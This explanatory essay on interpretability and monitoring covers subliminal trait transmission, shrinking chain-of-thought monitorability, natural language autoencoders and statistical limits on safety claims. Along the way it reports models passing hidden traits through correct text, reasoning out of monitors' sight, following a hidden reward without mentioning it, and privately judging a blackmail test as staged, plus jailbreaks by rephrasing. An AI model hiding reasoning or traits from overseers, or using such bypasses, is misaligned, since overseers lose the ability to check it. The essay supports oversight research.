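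So a short sentence can capture much of what the number lists convey, although finding it took a search guided by the model's own predictions. The sentence answers part of the training question by describing what the teacher's prompt was like. It does not explain why a love of cats favours certain numbers, and it is not a student's explanation of itself. A student asked where its preference came from would have even less information, because the number lists are no longer in its context.

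### Sound reasoning that carries a trait

Chains of thought can transmit a trait from one model to another, even when they are about something else. In Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues' *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school maths problems. The researchers removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal, and trained student models on the rest.

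In Gemma-3-4B, the probability of the teacher's preferred animal rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points during training, while it hardly changed in students of teachers with no preference. Training on the reasoning also raised the students' accuracy on maths problems by 23.9 points, as intended. In three Qwen models and a Llama model, the animal's probability rose by about one point or less, and for two of them the margin of error includes zero. Gemma acquired more of the preference from reasoning than from number lists (13.3 points against 2.2), but Qwen2.5-7B acquired less (0.3 against 9.1).

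Yanagisawa and colleagues checked the final answers but not every line, so some solutions may have contained errors. Transmission does not require errors, though. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a favourite animal to paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Students built on the same model acquired the preference strongly for two of five animals and weakly for two others. The study could not rule out subtle differences in meaning between these paraphrases and a neutral teacher's, and no human readers checked the paraphrases for accuracy.

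Text can carry a trait in this way because its content does not fully determine its wording. A solution to a maths problem can begin a line with "so" or "therefore", and can add the apples before or after the pears. If a solution offers 15 such choices between two equally good options, it can carry 15 bits unrelated to the maths, and 1,000 such solutions can carry 15,000. A preference only has to make some of these options slightly more likely for the text to carry it.

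A reader who checks such a solution can therefore find every step correct and still miss the trait it passes on. Testing for faithfulness would not help either, because the chain of thought may include everything that led to the answer "42". The love of cats influenced only the choice between "so" and "therefore", which the reasoning was never meant to explain. Asking the model to justify its wording as well would produce more text with more arbitrary choices.

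### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs, but that this advantage might be fragile.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning down and their ability to control what their written reasoning looks like. Both abilities make written reasoning less informative. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as the base model's perplexity falls, and some changes in architecture also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token,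 so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that low perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to work without written reasoning. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress in base models tends to make them harder to monitor.

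Biases like those that one model passes to another through lists of numbers can affect a model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. As models do more of their work without writing it down, they can also leave out deliberate steps of a calculation, and the chain of thought may still read as complete.

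## What can be done without a short mechanism

Even without a short mechanism for a behaviour or a reliable account of it from the model, developers can trace the behaviour to the model's training, measure how often it occurs, or change it. OpenAI, for example, reduced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins without finding where in the network the habit came from. Developers can also use tools that describe the model's activations in words.

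### Tracing a behaviour to its training

Biderman and colleagues think AI developers train a model first and patch its unwanted behaviours afterwards, much as film crews leave problems to be "fixed in post" by editors. They propose judging progress towards a science of training by three abilities: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces chosen properties.

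Researchers can routinely predict a model's loss in advance, but they can't yet predict most other properties, such as which passages a large model will memorize. Designing a model to have a chosen property is even further off. Suppose a developer wants the share of women among the engineers an image generator draws to match their share in the workforce. Matching that share in the training images is not enough, and no known training method gives the desired result.

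Explaining a behaviour after it has appeared can be easier. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this with a tool that describes activations in words. For one prompt that led to a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

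The researchers guessed that some of the fine-tuning data contained prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is a good answer to the training question and gives the developer something to correct, but it required access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. Finding suspicious examples also doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Retraining without them would be a better test.

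That test would show different things depending on what "caused" means. Biderman and colleagues distinguish two questions that researchers often confuse: how the behaviour would change if developers altered the data, reshuffled it and trained again, and how an example affected this particular model in the run that actually took place. The answers can differ for a behaviour that depends on the seed. Suppose a joke about goblins makes goblins more common in half of all runs and less common by the same amount in the other half. Its average effect is zero, but it may still be a main cause of the habit in the one model that a company released.

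Explanations from training can also come too late. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

### Counting how often it happens

Anyone who can run a model can measure how often it behaves in a certain way, whether the mechanism is compact or diffuse. The difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Suppose a developer trains $n$ copies of a model from different seeds and none of them has a certain trait. At 95% confidence, the share of seeds that would produce the trait could still be as high as

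$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

because at that share, $n$ runs without the trait would happen only 5% of the time.

| Training runs, none with the trait | Share of seeds that could still produce it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

PolyPythias has ten training runs at each model size. Even if none of the ten shows a trait, a quarter of all seeds could still produce it. If four of the ten show it, the true share of seeds that produce it could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Developers of frontier models usually have only one run.

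Running more prompts takes much less compute than training another model. If a model gives 3,000 answers without showing the trait, its rate is probably below 0.1% for prompts of that kind. But all 3,000 answers come from a model trained with one seed, so they don't show what training with another seed would produce. The test would also probably miss a trait that appears once in 100,000 answers, which has about a 3% chance of turning up in 3,000 answers but would appear about 100 times a day in a product that gives ten million answers a day.

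Averages over seeds can mislead. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that when an ability is at the limit of what a model can do, runs from different seeds fall into separate clusters that generalize in different ways. If half of the runs always show a behaviour and the other half never do, the average rate of 50% doesn't match any run.

Counts of a behaviour in one model version are also an unreliable guide to the next. Mentions of goblins dropped in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but a forecast for GPT-5.5 based on that drop would have been wrong.

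### Changing the behaviour anyway

Some repairs work without a full explanation of the behaviour. Splitting a glitch token into ordinary tokens usually fixes the failure, and undoing a student model's shift along one direction removes much of its preference for cats. These repairs didn't require knowing why ChatGPT wrote "distribute" in response to a glitch token, or why training on certain numbers produces a preference for cats.

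A repair of this kind may fix only the symptom. Biderman and colleagues recount that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", so OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Google Photos once labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed attempts to correct this, Google switched off the recognition of primates, and the app still cannot recognize gorillas.

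Safety training has similar gaps. Models that refuse a harmful request may comply when a user rephrases it in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo the refusals.

A developer therefore has to test more than the behaviour the intervention targets. Running unrelated tasks before and after the intervention can reveal side effects. Rephrasing the prompts and repeating the test after further fine-tuning can show whether the change lasts. Comparing the intervention with a random change of the same size also helps, because almost any large disturbance to a network will disrupt some behaviour.

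Even a successful intervention may not show what the changed component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs). In their zebra finch example, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but a bird that permanently loses the region soon recovers its song. The brief silencing disrupted the song by disturbing other regions downstream.

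When researchers ablate attention heads, later components can also make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A trait that disappears on 100 test prompts after an ablation may therefore survive on others.

### Turning activations into text

The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to study the language switching is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector of activations $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error:

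$$\mathcal{L} = E\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study and first train on ordinary summaries of text, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The method needs no labelled examples of what an activation means. In the finished versions, the reconstructor recovers 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Editing a description of a model's activations can also change what the model does. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but put a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations at the end of that line. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much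 more common, while a random vector had less effect. In another test, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time.

Descriptions of a model's activations can include things that its chain of thought leaves out. In a simulated test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude did not mention in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. A description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

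Anthropic has reorganized its interpretability research partly around detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to seek a full understanding of networks' mechanisms but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects models' activations. Anthropic had already used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

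NLA descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. They could check only claims about the input text, so claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less accurate.

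It is also unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout their NLAs' training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that, with more training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Chen slowed this increase by training the NLA to describe the range of activations compatible with a description instead of a single vector.

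*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the tools help with questions an auditor might ask, and some results were encouraging. The small model Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so the descriptions can add less in this kind of test when the model is stronger.

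The tools did less well at explaining why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, followed by one question with the mark beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error. A second model then tried to judge from an NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of their changes to the method raised it.

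Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation when explaining why a model wrote one word and not another, because the explanation depends on what the model would have done under different conditions. Editing the prompt and running the model again tests this more directly.

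Small biases are likely to be especially hard to detect this way. Training rewards a description for helping to recover the whole vector. If a trait's direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out reduces the variance recovered by at most 0.1 percentage points, and 20 to 40% is already missing. Student models that acquired a preference for cats from number lists would make a good test, because researchers already know which direction to look for.

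### Whether to keep looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms started from a mistaken assumption. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. In such complex systems, huge numbers of weak interactions produce the behaviour, so a description of the parts may be useless even if it is correct. They also doubt that a paragraph could explain terabytes of weights, because if it could, developers could probably have made the model far smaller.

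This last argument applies to explanations of a whole model, not to a short account of one behaviour. Their point about edge cases is harder to answer, because a short description keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, where the risks often are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. The components they identified explained less of its behaviour when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

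They propose starting instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. The vector in the cat-loving students is a result of this kind, and it is far shorter than the network. They therefore object mainly to explanations in terms of neurons and circuits, and a short description at a higher level would be compatible with their view.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet strongly in 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in AI, like an MRI scan, within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As evidence, the essay cites the discovery of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. It also describes an exercise in which several teams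 looked for a flaw that others had deliberately put into a model. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The two sides are closer than you would expect from their titles. A doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without tracing the patient's thoughts, and even Hendrycks and Hiscott think a similar scan would be useful for AI.

Since then, two leading teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress by experiment. Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Anthropic's team described its change of priorities a year later. These decisions are evidence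 about what researchers expect to be useful soon, but weaker evidence about whether short mechanisms exist, because a team may abandon a search only because it is slow.

To make their case, the sceptics would have to take a method that reliably finds mechanisms researchers have planted in large networks and show that it finds none for important behaviours in ordinary models. They would also have to show that higher-level descriptions predict the edge cases that circuits miss. The optimists would have to give a short account of a behaviour that now looks diffuse, such as the wrong answers to glitch tokens, and show that the account correctly predicts new cases. They would need to do this in models as large as the ones people use, without months of work for each behaviour.

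### Shorter descriptions in the weights

A behaviour may look diffuse only because researchers have divided the network into the wrong parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find better parts by taking the weights themselves to pieces. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece of the matrix responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes in one direction, $u_c$. A piece can span several attention heads, so a computation that seems scattered among heads may need only a few pieces. An extra term contains whatever the sum of the pieces leaves out, so the total always equals the original matrix exactly.

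A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token, and training keeps their number as small as possible. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged. Earlier versions of the method tested random combinations, but the new version searches for the most damaging ones.

This difference matters a lot for diffuse behaviours. Suppose 10,000 pieces each change the score of a word by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half of the pieces typically changes the score by only about

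$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$$

so a random test would suggest that none of them matters. But removing just the 5,000 pieces that raise the score lowers it by 5. A search for the worst combination would find this and force the method to count many of the pieces as necessary.

The method could therefore better measure how diffuse a behaviour is. But worst-case tests, like the compact proofs, can make a mechanism look complicated when its small errors would cancel out in normal use.

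Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Most of the pieces were interpretable, including parts of attention computations that involve several heads. The researchers also used the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons. This is evidence that some of the structure in the weights can be described more briefly than by listing heads and neurons. However, the model is tiny by current standards, and no one has yet shown that the method can shorten the description of a behaviour that seems to depend on chance.

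### Which safety claims this can support

A partial explanation can be enough to show that a trait is present. If an NLA repeatedly describes a suspicion of being tested, and does so less often when researchers make the test more realistic, the model probably represents that suspicion. A partial explanation can also support the claim that a direction contributes to a behaviour, or that removing the direction makes the behaviour rarer under the conditions tested.

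Showing that a trait is absent is much harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed it. If 1% of a transcript's tokens would produce such a description, the chance that all 50 miss it is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

Describing more tokens would help, but running NLAs on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This made fabricated information easier to detect, because traces of it appeared throughout the fabricated passage, but it hid a secret word that appeared mostly in descriptions of tokens at the start of the model's answer. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore cannot know whether averaging will help.

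Using several methods together helps only if they miss different things. Three independent methods that each miss half of all cases would together miss one in eight. But if all three depend on a trait having a strong, consistent direction in the activations, they may all miss the same diffuse trait. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

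A developer could still make a narrower claim, for example that this version of the model shows a trait in fewer than 0.1% of its answers to a certain kind of prompt. To claim more from a search of the activations, the developer would have to train similar traits into other copies of the model, including some spread thinly through the weights, and report how many the search found.
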